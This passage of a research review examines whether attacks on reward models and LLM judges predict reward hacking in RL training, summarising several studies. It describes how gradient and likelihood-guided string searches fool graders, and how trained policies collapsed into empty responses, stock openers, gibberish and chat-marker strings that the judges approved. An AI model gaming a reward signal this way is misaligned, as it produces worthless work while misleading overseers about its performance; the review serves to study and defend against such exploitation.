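The controls show that the policy had to learn which kinds of gibberish the reward model overrated. The reward model doesn't simply give high scores to unfamiliar text, since random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers. Shuffling doesn't explain the result either. With the Llama-based model, shuffled responses averaged −18.15 before training, even lower than random tokens, and only about 1% beat GPT-5's answers.

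This gibberish may not be a universal trigger that someone could paste into any response. When the researchers cut responses from the variant with two vocabularies to their first 1,792 tokens, the score on the Llama-based model fell from above 30 to about 7. The high score depended on nearly all of the 2,048 tokens, the maximum length the policy could write during training.

### Why ordinary training seldom gets there

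TOMPA shows that policy training with access only to scores can produce gibberish as strange as the output of gradient attacks. To get this result, the researchers both disrupted the policy's preference for natural language and removed the KL penalty. They don't report a run with the normal vocabulary and no penalty, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Other experiments suggest that the shuffle isn't always necessary. Ziegler and colleagues' policy produced gibberish with its normal vocabulary once they removed the penalty. Adv-RM's policy, also using its normal vocabulary, learned to put gibberish in the middle of long responses when the reward favored bad text. But an ordinary policy in the same study still wrote mostly good responses after training for three times the best number of steps.

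The rarity of gibberish in ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence that a scorer would give it a low score. A top-ranked reward model scored it higher than GPT-5's answers. The usual protection for such a scorer is that policies start far from that kind of text. A developer who removes the KL penalty, or starts from a model that already writes strange text, loses some of that protection.

Neither Adv-RM nor TOMPA targeted a sentiment or toxicity classifier. Their results probably carry over better when the reward is a classifier's log-odds than when it is a probability, because log-odds, like reward model scores, have no fixed upper limit. With a probability, gibberish can score only slightly higher than ordinary praise. Length may matter too, since TOMPA's responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, although Ziegler and colleagues' gibberish scored high with only 24 tokens.

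## The same scorers attacked and then used as rewards

Adv-RM and TOMPA used policy training itself as the attack. A developer who wants an early warning needs an attack that takes less compute, and two studies each tried one on scorers that also served as rewards. Tiwari and colleagues tested models that grade mathematics step by step, and Li and colleagues tested language-model judges.

### A token attack on three graders

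Someone has to combine a process reward model's step scores into a single reward. Tiwari and colleagues used two rules because their models do different jobs. The Skywork models estimate the probability that a solution will succeed, so the reward was the score of the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest score of any step:

$$R_{\text{Skywork}} = r_n \qquad\qquad R_{\text{Qwen}} = \min(r_1, \ldots, r_n)$$

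The researchers searched for one string of up to 100 tokens that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition. Like HotFlip, the search used gradients, but it began with a blend of many tokens in each position and gradually forced each blend toward a single token. For the Skywork models, they put the string after the solution. For the Qwen model, they put it between the question and the solution, because text that follows the first wrong step can't affect that step's score. They then added the string to eight solutions to 2025 problems. The table shows the average scores without the string and with 100 tokens added.

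| Scorer | Solutions used in the search | Held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The string for Skywork-1.5B is a universal trigger. Such strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The string for Skywork-7B had little effect. The test used only eight solutions and one random seed, so the small changes in the last two rows could easily be noise, but the 0.619 jump for Skywork-1.5B is too large to dismiss as noise.

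The Qwen result is harder to interpret because the search failed. It lowered the score it was meant to raise, even on the solutions it trained on. Tiwari and colleagues think the minimum rule is responsible, because tokens that raise one step's score lower another's. A better search might still have found a string that worked.

### Training against two of them

The researchers next trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, using the score from one grader, either Skywork-1.5B or Qwen-7B, as the only reward. They did not train a policy against Skywork-7B, so there is no training result to compare with its partial resistance to the tokens.

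With Skywork-1.5B as the reward, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Skywork's score is meant to be a probability of success, so we can estimate exploitability by comparing the score directly with accuracy. The score rose by about 0.7 and accuracy by at most 0.04, a gap of at least about 0.66.

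With Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is almost the same as one of the openers that Zhao and colleagues' judges accepted.

The minimum rule explains how Qwen-7B could resist the inserted tokens and still fail as a reward. The attack had to leave the flawed solution in place, so if the wrong step scored 0.2, the whole solution could score at most 0.2 unless the tokens raised that step's score. The policy didn't have to keep a flawed solution, so it could write a single harmless sentence, whose high score would become the score of the whole solution.

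TextFooler and similar attacks on sentiment classifiers have the same limitation, because they must also keep most of the original text. A test meant to predict exploitation should therefore also include responses that omit the content entirely, which takes no optimization.

Before the token attack, Tiwari and colleagues ran a test that showed signs of the problem. They made eight kinds of fixed edit to ordinary solutions and to the questions. Qwen-7B's score fell by an average of 0.85 when they changed the numbers in a question so that they contradicted the solution, but by only 0.07 when they removed the question, compared with 0.20 for Skywork-7B. Qwen-7B evidently uses the question to find contradictions, and a response with no content doesn't have any.

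Both graders might have looked better on easier problems. AIME problems are far too hard for a policy of this size, so its honest attempts produced almost no correct answers to reinforce. Policies likewise exploited Lyu and colleagues' judges only on hard problems.

### How much of the gain was style

In another of the fixed edits, GPT-4o rephrased a solution without changing its mathematics. This lowered the average score by 0.02 for Skywork-7B and 0.01 for Qwen-7B. From these numbers alone, a developer would conclude that wording has little effect on either grader's scores.

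The researchers then rephrased the solutions that the trained policy had written for the 2025 problems. Skywork-1.5B gave the untrained policy's solutions an average of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's average fell to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so it doesn't reflect better reasoning. Most of it probably also came from exploiting features that rewording leaves intact.

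The fixed test's 0.02 contrasts sharply with the 43% here, but the first comes from Skywork-7B and the second from Skywork-1.5B. The smaller model may be more sensitive to wording in general. The comparison also lacks a control that rephrases the untrained policy's solutions. If rephrasing lowered their score by 0.02 as well, the share due to style would be 38% instead of 43%, and a larger drop would reduce it further.

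Still, a fixed test can miss this kind of exploit because it measures the average effect of rewording unoptimized text, where wordings that the grader overrates are mixed with wordings that it underrates. Training makes the overrated wordings more common. A sentiment classifier could likewise give stable scores to a thousand reworded reviews but overrate the brochure prose that Khalifa and colleagues' policy learned to write.

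### Searching among likely strings

Li and colleagues designed their attack, AdvJudge-Zero, to find strings that a policy might plausibly write. The search uses a language model's own predictions as its source of candidates:

1. Give the model a question and a heading that announces the solution, without the reference answer.
2. Take the 300 likeliest first tokens, extend them to 200 two-token strings, and continue up to seven tokens, keeping fewer strings at each length. This yields about 690 candidates per question.
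3. Put each candidate where the response belongs in the complete judging prompt, and check whether the judge accepts it.
4. Repeat this for 50 questions and rank the strings by how many verdicts they flip and by how strongly they do so.

The check in the third step compares the judge's scores for its two possible replies:

$$F = z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}}$$

Here *z* is the score the model computes for a token before converting scores to probabilities. The quantity −*F* equals the log-odds of "yes" against "no", and a string succeeds when *F* is negative. The search takes 30 to 40 minutes on a single A100 processor for one judge and one set of questions.

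To see how natural the strings were, the researchers measured their perplexity. For a string of *n* tokens *a*₁ to *aₙ* after a prompt *x*, this is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(a_t \mid x, a_1 \ldots a_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 100 on (geometric) average, so a string of n tokens has probability 100⁻ⁿ. For comparison, Li and colleagues generated three-token strings with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used gradient attack that works much like HotFlip. For each question, they recorded the lowest perplexity among each method's strings. It was between 1 million and 100 million for the gradient attack and between 1 and 100 for AdvJudge-Zero.

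These perplexities can be converted into the probability that a policy samples a string. A three-token string has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ at a perplexity of one million, which is a thousand times smaller than that of the invented trigger in the worked example. The probability is one in a million at a perplexity of 100, and one in a thousand at a perplexity of 10. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs produced 8,000 responses, so the string with a perplexity of 10 would appear about eight times in a run, the one with a perplexity of 100 would probably not appear, and the one with a perplexity of one million would never appear. The comparison is approximate because the researchers computed perplexity with a 7-billion-parameter model and trained a much smaller policy. For the string to be the whole response, the policy must also stop after it, which lowers the probability further.

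The search worked on all six general-purpose judges tested. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that flipped the verdict. That percentage grows with the number of strings tried. For Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH problems, the best string flipped 33% of verdicts, the best 70 together flipped 71%, and all 936 flipped 99.85%. A policy usually settles on one or two strings, so the success rate of a single string better indicates what training could exploit. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the response "Okay," alone flipped between 50% and 87% of verdicts, depending on the question set.

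In these tests, the string replaced the response. The researchers also appended strings to plausible wrong answers, a test they consider more realistic for judges in everyday use. Success fell to 23% for Qwen3-30B and 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but remained at 58% for Omni-Judge, a Llama-based model fine-tuned to grade mathematics. Replacement is the more relevant test for policy training because a policy can stop attempting an answer, as the policies that collapsed onto openers did.

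### Forty training runs

Li and colleagues tested whether the attack predicted trouble in training, using 20 training runs with Qwen3-30B and 20 with a hardened version of it. The policy had only half a billion parameters, and the problems came from MATH and a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

The researchers had hardened the judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers labeled "yes". The rest, labeled "no", were divided about equally among bare strings from the search, ordinary wrong answers, and strings inside sentences such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The strings all came from Qwen models, but the judge's error rate on strings from Llama and Gemma models still fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. The judge continued to accept 99.9% of correct answers. The same method transferred much less well to Omni-Judge.

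| Problems | Judge | Collapsed runs | Wrong responses approved per run, median | Mean | Approved responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 5 of 10 | 168 | 655 | 52.5% |
| MATH | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 40 | 42 | 87.9% |
| Arithmetic | Original | 3 of 10 | 86 | 665 | 78.6% |
| Arithmetic | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 17 | 27 | 96.7% |

A run counts as collapsed here if the judge approved at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000. That is 2.5%, so some of these runs were much milder than a policy that gives every prompt the same reply. Others were severe, and one arithmetic run had 5,629 wrong approvals. All eight collapses were among the 20 unhardened runs, which would happen by chance only about once in 600 times if hardening made no difference.

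Hardening the judge did not make every run useful. Two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge ended with responses averaging under 30 words, compared with five of the ten with the original judge. The measure of correctness was crude, since a response passed if it contained the reference answer anywhere or if its number matched.

Most of the policies' exploits differed from the strings the search had found. Of the 13,190 wrong responses that the original judge approved, 11,594 were empty, and the search never tried an empty response. In one run, the policy wrote coherent mathematics for 150 steps, then shortened its responses and was writing nothing by step 170. In between, it produced gibberish that repeated "AuthProvider" more than 30 times. The clearest matches with the search results imitated the text that separates turns in a chat, for instance by repeating "Assistant" or writing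 "You are a helpful assistant". These made up a little over 230 responses, about 2% of the total.

By the literal standard, the policies rediscovered very little of the attack, but the hardening result suggests that both exploited the same weakness. Training the judge to reject the search's strings reduced the number of empty responses it approved from 11,594 to 74, even though no string in the search was empty. Some of this reduction may have come from the ordinary wrong answers in the hardening examples, which would have made the judge stricter in general.

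The judges' internal states offer some further support. Li and colleagues recorded how each successful string changed the internal state from which a judge computes its verdict, using three smaller judges. A single direction accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in these changes, compared with less than 0.1% if the changes were random. Strings that look nothing alike may therefore work in much the same way. The researchers examined only successful strings, which makes some similarity unavoidable, and did not examine the judge from the training runs.

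A stronger policy, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the same judge less. Its three MATH runs against the unhardened judge ended with 96, 164 and 191 wrong approvals, all below the threshold for collapse. This policy could solve more of the problems, so it could earn the reward more often by answering correctly.

### The verifier that looked nearly immune

Li and colleagues also used General-Verifier, one of the judges that Zhao and colleagues had tested, as the reward in five runs. All five collapsed, and about half of each run's 8,000 responses were wrong but approved. Yet Zhao and colleagues' strings had fooled General-Verifier on fewer than 4% of questions. Taken at face value, this would be the best available example of a scorer that resists attack but works very poorly as a reward.

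Other measurements contradict the low figure. When Zhao and colleagues tested General-Verifier on MATH, it accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of the problems, more often than it accepted "Thought process:". Huang and colleagues found that it accepted misleading opening phrases 22.1% of the time, gibberish 18.1% and stray symbols 5.9%. The rate for stray symbols falls within the range Zhao and colleagues found for punctuation, from 1.3% for a period to 8.3% for a colon.

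Differences in the prompt can't explain the gap, since Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues print the same prompt for this model. Software trimming the blank space before it reached the model wouldn't be enough to explain it either, because trimming would leave "Thought process:" intact.

The most likely cause is how Li and colleagues read the verdict. The prompt tells General-Verifier to reason step by step and finish with "Final Decision: Yes" or "Final Decision: No". Their method reads the verdict from the first token of the reply, and their evaluation settings cut replies off after five tokens. They checked that five general-purpose judges put the verdict first, but General-Verifier was not among them. If it began with its reasoning, as instructed, the first five tokens would contain no verdict, and the attack would probably count as a failure. Zhao and colleagues extracted a verdict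 from 99.8% of its replies.

One result complicates this explanation. In a separate test, Li and colleagues wrote responses that contained a fake "Ground Truth Answer" heading followed by a matching answer. These responses fooled General-Verifier on 32% of 100 MATH problems, and it accepted about 99% of correct answers in the same test. The test must have captured the model's verdicts somehow, perhaps by letting it finish its reply. Li and colleagues conclude that the model resists their kind of string but not attacks in general.

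The training runs fit the explanation based on truncated replies. The policy's responses were often cut off before reaching an answer, and General-Verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response. A test that checks only the start of a reply can't detect this error, because it happens later. A blank response probably also leads the verifier to supply the missing answer. General-Verifier was therefore probably vulnerable all along, so its collapsed runs are poor evidence that a scorer can resist attacks and still fail as a reward.

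Strings from Llama models fooled Omni-Judge on 99% of questions, and strings from other families on 30%. But when Li and colleagues trained the small policy against it, the run did not collapse even without hardening. They say this is because the policy never wrote the chat markers that fool Omni-Judge, and the judge rejected its empty responses. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that Omni-Judge accepted a blank space on 49.4% of MATH problems. Its prompt also asks for the student's answer before the verdict, so the lack of collapse may partly reflect how the training software read the replies.

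The content of the prompt can matter just as much. Qwen2.5-72B accepted stray symbols 0.4% of the time in Huang and colleagues' tests, but it accepted a lone colon on 86.6% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Huang and colleagues appear to have left the question out of the prompt for general-purpose judges, and Zhao and colleagues found that doing so nearly eliminates this model's errors on MATH. A judge's attack success rate therefore applies only to the prompt and the method of reading the reply that were tested, so a developer should keep both the same in training. This is much less of a problem for a sentiment classifier, which has no prompt and returns its score directly.

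### What a few scorers can establish

Huang and colleagues add three more scorers that researchers both attacked and used as rewards. Each worked alongside a rule-based checker and judged only the answers that the rules had rejected. The first is the verifier that their policy learned to exploit, which they had fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The second is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without that fine-tuning. The third is xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without written reasoning. The table's attack figures for these three are for attacks with stray symbols.

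| Scorer | Result of the attack | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | Held-out score 0.305 → 0.924 | Exploited |
| Qwen-7B (process reward model) | Held-out score 0.287 → 0.245 | Exploited |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% of verdicts flipped | 8 of 20 runs collapsed |
| Qwen3-30B, hardened | 0.4% | 0 of 20 collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 30% to 99% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | Under 4%, or up to 66.8% on MATH | 5 of 5 collapsed |
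| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier | 29.5% | Exploited |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | No sign of exploitation |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | No sign of exploitation |

The Qwen process reward model withstood a token attack but gave full marks to an empty opener, so a scorer that withstands one attack isn't necessarily safe to use as a reward. Withstanding the token attack doesn't show that the scorer was robust, because the attack was weak and tested the wrong kind of text.

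The evidence is weaker for exceptions in the other direction, where a policy doesn't exploit a scorer that attacks can fool. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was nearly as easy to fool as the verifier fine-tuned from it and accepted gibberish about twice as often, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned verifier. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original model's flaws. Chance could also explain the result, since half of Li and colleagues' MATH runs against a very vulnerable judge did not collapse.

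The rows can't be combined into a correlation because the attacks, policies, problems and numbers of runs all differ. The only controlled comparison with repeated runs is between Qwen3-30B before and after hardening, where attack success and exploitation both fell. Even there, a judge with a true collapse rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of showing no collapses in 20 runs.

xVerify-3B is the most like a sentiment classifier, since it goes straight to a verdict. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training, and Huang and colleagues credit its lack of written reasoning, which leaves an attacker nothing to steer. That can't be sufficient protection, however. The sentiment classifiers that fell for "comedy comedy blutarsky" didn't write out any reasoning either.

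## Whether robustness to attack predicts exploitability

Testing a handful of scorers isn't enough to establish whether attack results predict exploitation in general. Some studies instead harden a scorer and compare policies trained against the original and the hardened version. Others test many scorers and correlate the results with the quality of the policies trained against each one. Nearly all of these studies use reward models rather than classifiers.

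### Hardening against several attacks

Tamber and colleagues ran the broadest hardening experiment. They attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model, mostly by editing rejected responses until they outscored the ones people preferred. These edits raise the score, which is also what a policy is optimized to do.

Three of the attacks make many small edits in sequence. "Simple edits" inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words, HotFlip swaps tokens, and the third makes swaps using a masked model, like BERT-Attack. A fourth attack, sentence injection, adds an unrelated sentence to a good response and succeeds if the score rises at all.

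To harden the model against simple edits, HotFlip or injection, the researchers edited each training response once and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + w\,\max\bigl(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\bigr)^2$$

Here 𝓛<sub>pref</sub> is the ordinary loss for predicting preferences, *y′* is the edited version of response *y*, and *w* sets the strength of the hardening. The penalty is zero unless the edit raises the score. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the vectors that represent the text's tokens inside the model, without changing the text. Paraphrase training penalizes any difference in score between a response and a paraphrase of it. Combined hardening used every method except paraphrase training. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after hardening at medium strength.

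| Hardening method | Simple edits | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Sentence injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

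Resistance to one attack carried over only partly to the others. HotFlip training also helped against simple edits, and at high strength it cut their success rate to 30.3%, almost as low as training on simple edits did (29.7%). But no method gave much protection against masked-model swaps at medium strength. Combined hardening raised the average number of swaps needed from 49 to 83, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

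Hardening had the least effect on masked-model swaps, which are the closest of these attacks to ordinary writing and so the weakness a policy is most likely to exploit. But some of the attack's successes may not be clear errors. In one printed example, the rejected response is a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps, its first five steps are unchanged, but the ending warns that generating racist content is illegal, which a reader might also consider an improvement.

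The size of the search also affects these figures. For a model that scores documents for a search engine, high-strength hardening seemed to cut the success rate of simple edits from 72% to 9% with a small search. With the larger search, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78%.

### What the policies gained

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against each of three reward models of the same size, one unhardened and two with combined hardening at medium and high strength. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. At a KL penalty weight of 0.01, it preferred the policy trained on the medium-strength model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on the unhardened model in 42.6%, a small but statistically significant difference. High-strength hardening brought no significant further gain. Policies trained on hardened models also drifted less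 from the starting model.

Tamber and colleagues conclude that the hardened models were harder to exploit. However, medium-strength hardening also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks from 66.9% to 67.8%, so the policies optimized against it might have been better just because it judged normal text better. The high-strength model is a fairer test because its accuracy was 67.1%, almost the same as the unhardened model's. Policies optimized against it outperformed those optimized against the unhardened model by a similar margin, so robustness itself probably contributed.

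The results at different penalty weights fit this explanation less well. A weaker penalty allows more exploitation, so hardening should have helped more at a weight of 0.01 than at 0.02. On the judge's scale from −2 to 2, the hardened models' average advantage was 0.07 at the weaker penalty and 0.10 at the stronger one, though this difference may be noise.

The smaller drift is only indirect evidence of less exploitation. According to the best-policy formula, a policy drifts less whenever its outputs' highest scores are closer to the rest, whether or not those high scores are deserved. The researchers reduced this problem by rescaling each reward model's scores to have the same average and spread on the starting model's responses. But hardening could still have lowered the highest scores, including deserved ones.

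The experiment doesn't measure exploitability because it didn't track a gold score for the policies during training. The unhardened model may not have been exploited much, since its policy beat the starting model in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 39.2%. The attack results come from 3-billion-parameter models, not the 8-billion-parameter ones used for these policies, and they don't include the high-strength combination.

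### Rewording without a search

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models with 28 fixed transformations, such as typos, repeated translation and extra quotation marks. None of these should change which of two responses a model ranks higher. Seven of the models output a score directly. Among those seven, the model with the highest accuracy on untransformed inputs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

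One of the transformations that Wu and colleagues applied to the RewardBench benchmark revealed a shortcut that a policy could use. In the mathematics part, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every wrong one has it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. A policy trained against that model might learn to box its answers whether or not they were right.

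The researchers also hardened a reward model by training it to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. Hardening reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the transformations from 15.3 points to 7.9 on ordinary chat prompts, and from 16.6 points to 8.7 on harder ones. But it also lowered accuracy on the unaltered prompts, from 93.6% to 90.5% on the ordinary set and from 70.6% to 66.4% on the harder set.

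The hardened model selected better outputs despite its lower accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a policy on responses picked this way. A language-model judge preferred the hardened model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Higher accuracy can't explain the gain, so this is cleaner evidence that robustness helps than the medium-strength result. However, best-of-64 sampling moves only about 3.2 nats from the starting model, so the experiment shows little about heavy optimization.

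Paraphrase training had almost no effect on the attacks in the table above. A developer who chose a hardening method by attack success rate would have rejected paraphrase training, even though it improved the outputs here. The two studies used different models and data, and Tamber and colleagues did not train a policy against their paraphrase-hardened model, so the results may not actually conflict.

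### Correlations across many scorers

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published correlation between a robustness test and policy results. The test measured how much ten kinds of rewrite lowered a reward model's confidence that the preferred response was better. Five kinds altered the prompt, such as by adding typos, and five altered the response, such as by replacing words with synonyms. Risk was calculated as the average fall in confidence divided by its standard deviation.

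The researchers picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models from a set of 26. They trained two policies against each model, one normally and one with altered prompts and responses, and GPT-4o compared the two policies. The correlation between a model's risk and the win rate of the policy trained on altered text was −0.881, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites.

The choice of models inflates this figure. If the measure separated the two groups perfectly but was useless for ranking the five models within each group, the correlation would still average −0.76. The outcome also differs from exploitability because it compares two policies trained against the same reward model, so a reward model that both policies exploited equally would look safe. The training alterations were the same kinds that the audit had tested, which makes a high correlation less surprising.

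Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had no significant weakness to any of the ten rewrites on chat prompts, yet the Adv-RM attack got high scores from it with responses that only repeated the prompt. The ten rewrites were applied to sensible responses, so they couldn't reveal an error that occurs only on useless ones.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, came closer to measuring exploitability. They used 14 reward models to choose among 1,024 sampled solutions to each mathematics problem. With *x* as the square root of KL, *g* as the reward model's curve and *f* as the gold curve, their measure of over-optimization is

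$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where *k* is the end of the measured range. With the share of correct answers as the gold score, γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the results of policies trained by reinforcement learning. Mild optimization by sampling can therefore reveal a good deal about a full training run. But measuring γ for one reward model takes over 500,000 sampled solutions, so the researchers looked for cheaper tests that predict it.

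The source of the wrong answers mattered most. In two tests, a reward model had to score a correct solution above three wrong ones. When the wrong solutions were stylistic variants of a single answer, test scores explained 21% of the variation in γ for one policy and 7% for another. When the wrong solutions came from different language models, and so contained more varied errors, the scores explained 92% and 74%. Neither test involved a search for attacks, so the result compares kinds of test text, not attack methods.

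### Ordinary accuracy as a rival predictor

Ordinary accuracy, the obvious alternative to an attack test, has a mixed record as a predictor of exploitability. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-*n* sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still differed considerably in how far policies over-optimized them.

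The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of predictor. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of language-model judges' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy performance. When the score also included a check of the judges' reasoning, the correlation reached 0.947 on one benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark correlates more strongly with policy quality than earlier ones do.

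The table shows these results on a common scale, without their signs. The figures for Zang and colleagues and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* are rank correlations.

| Measure of the scorer | Correlation with policy results after training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a multilingual benchmark | Under 0.32 | *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* |
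| Accuracy of a judge's verdicts | 0.22 to 0.38 | *R-Align* |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 0.61 | *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* |
| Accuracy on a cultural benchmark | Over 0.77 | *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* |
| Over-optimization measured by sampling | Over 0.84 | Kim and colleagues |
| Loss of confidence under rewrites | 0.88 | Zang and colleagues |
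| Verdicts and reasoning together | 0.95 | *R-Align* |

The top four figures probably overstate how well these measures would work elsewhere, since each comes from the paper that introduced the measure. None of the rows is an attack success rate.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on the text a policy will write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that in training, a reward model scores only the policy's own outputs. According to *RewardBench 2*, the same study found that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on its accuracy. *RewardBench 2* adds that training also depends on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family.

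The spread of scores matters when hardening a scorer. A scorer that gave every text the same score would resist every attack and have nothing to exploit, but a policy could learn nothing from it. A low attack success rate is therefore useful only if the scorer still separates good text from bad.

### Size, data and disagreement

The classic evidence on scorer size comes from Gao and colleagues. They used reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6 billion. With *d* as the square root of KL, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

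$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{size}} \ln d)$$

The value of α was about the same for every reward model, while β<sub>size</sub> (unrelated to the penalty weight β) fell as the models grew. The gold score peaks where ln *d* = α/β<sub>size</sub> − 1, so a small change in β<sub>size</sub> can move the peak far. With invented values of α = 1 and β<sub>size</sub> = 0.3, the gold score peaks at 106 nats. Lowering β<sub>size</sub> to 0.25 moves the peak to 403 nats.

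More training data also helped, once a reward model had more than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from. Gao and colleagues suspected that size and data both help solely by lowering the model's error on held-out comparisons, but found only weak evidence for this.

Later work supports the effect of size on over-optimization. Wolf and colleagues got consistently better policies from reward models with 160 million parameters than from ones with 70 million. But resistance to attack did not rise steadily with size in the three Skywork reward models that Tamber and colleagues attacked, which were trained on the same kind of data. Simple edits succeeded 86% of the time on the model with 1 billion parameters, 57% on the one with 3 billion and 84% on the one with 8 billion. HotFlip and masked-model swaps also succeeded least often on the 3-billion-parameter model.

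The work on size suggests that the largest Skywork model is also the hardest to exploit. If so, attack success would rank these three models wrongly by exploitability, but nobody has published policies trained against all three under the same conditions. The result does reduce the earlier concern that size might improve both measurements and so create a correlation between them.

Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same text, is another possible warning sign. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining several models to limit over-optimization. The policy's reward is usually either their average score or their lowest. Wolf and colleagues tried both with models from successive rounds of retraining. At the smaller size, averaging gave no significant gain over using the latest model alone. At the larger size, both methods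 improved substantially and nearly matched retraining on all the collected data.

These results concern ensembles as a defense, not as a way to rank scorers in advance. For prediction, disagreement among the models has the same limits as in Adv-RM. It misses flaws the models share, and it is informative mainly on extreme outputs. A developer would first need to produce such outputs, for example with an attack or a training run.

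Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a related signal from a single reward model. They calculate how small a change to the reward model's weights would make training discourage a response it had encouraged, and give less influence to responses for which a tiny change is enough. This reduced reward hacking in their tests. The method measures robustness to changes in the reward model, rather than to the changes in text that an attack would make.

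### Should developers choose rewards by attack tests?

The main evidence that robustness to attack predicts exploitability comes from training scorers to reject attacks. In experiments with token edits, judge-fooling strings and Adv-RM's responses, this training also led to better or less exploitative policies. Each experiment kept the scorer's size fixed, and the attacks looked quite different from one another. The simplest explanation is that attacks and policies often exploit the same weaknesses.

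*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that such weaknesses extend across tasks. The researchers trained one policy to exploit a reward model and a second model to detect exploits from the reward model's internal state. The policy learned to cheat on programming tasks and also became more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for sycophancy. A detector trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others.

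But a repair can make a scorer less exploitable even if robustness to attack doesn't predict exploitability across scorers. To test whether it does, a study would have to attack many scorers and also use each one as a reward. It would need about 20 scorers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6 at the usual 5% threshold, and about 47 to detect a correlation of 0.4.

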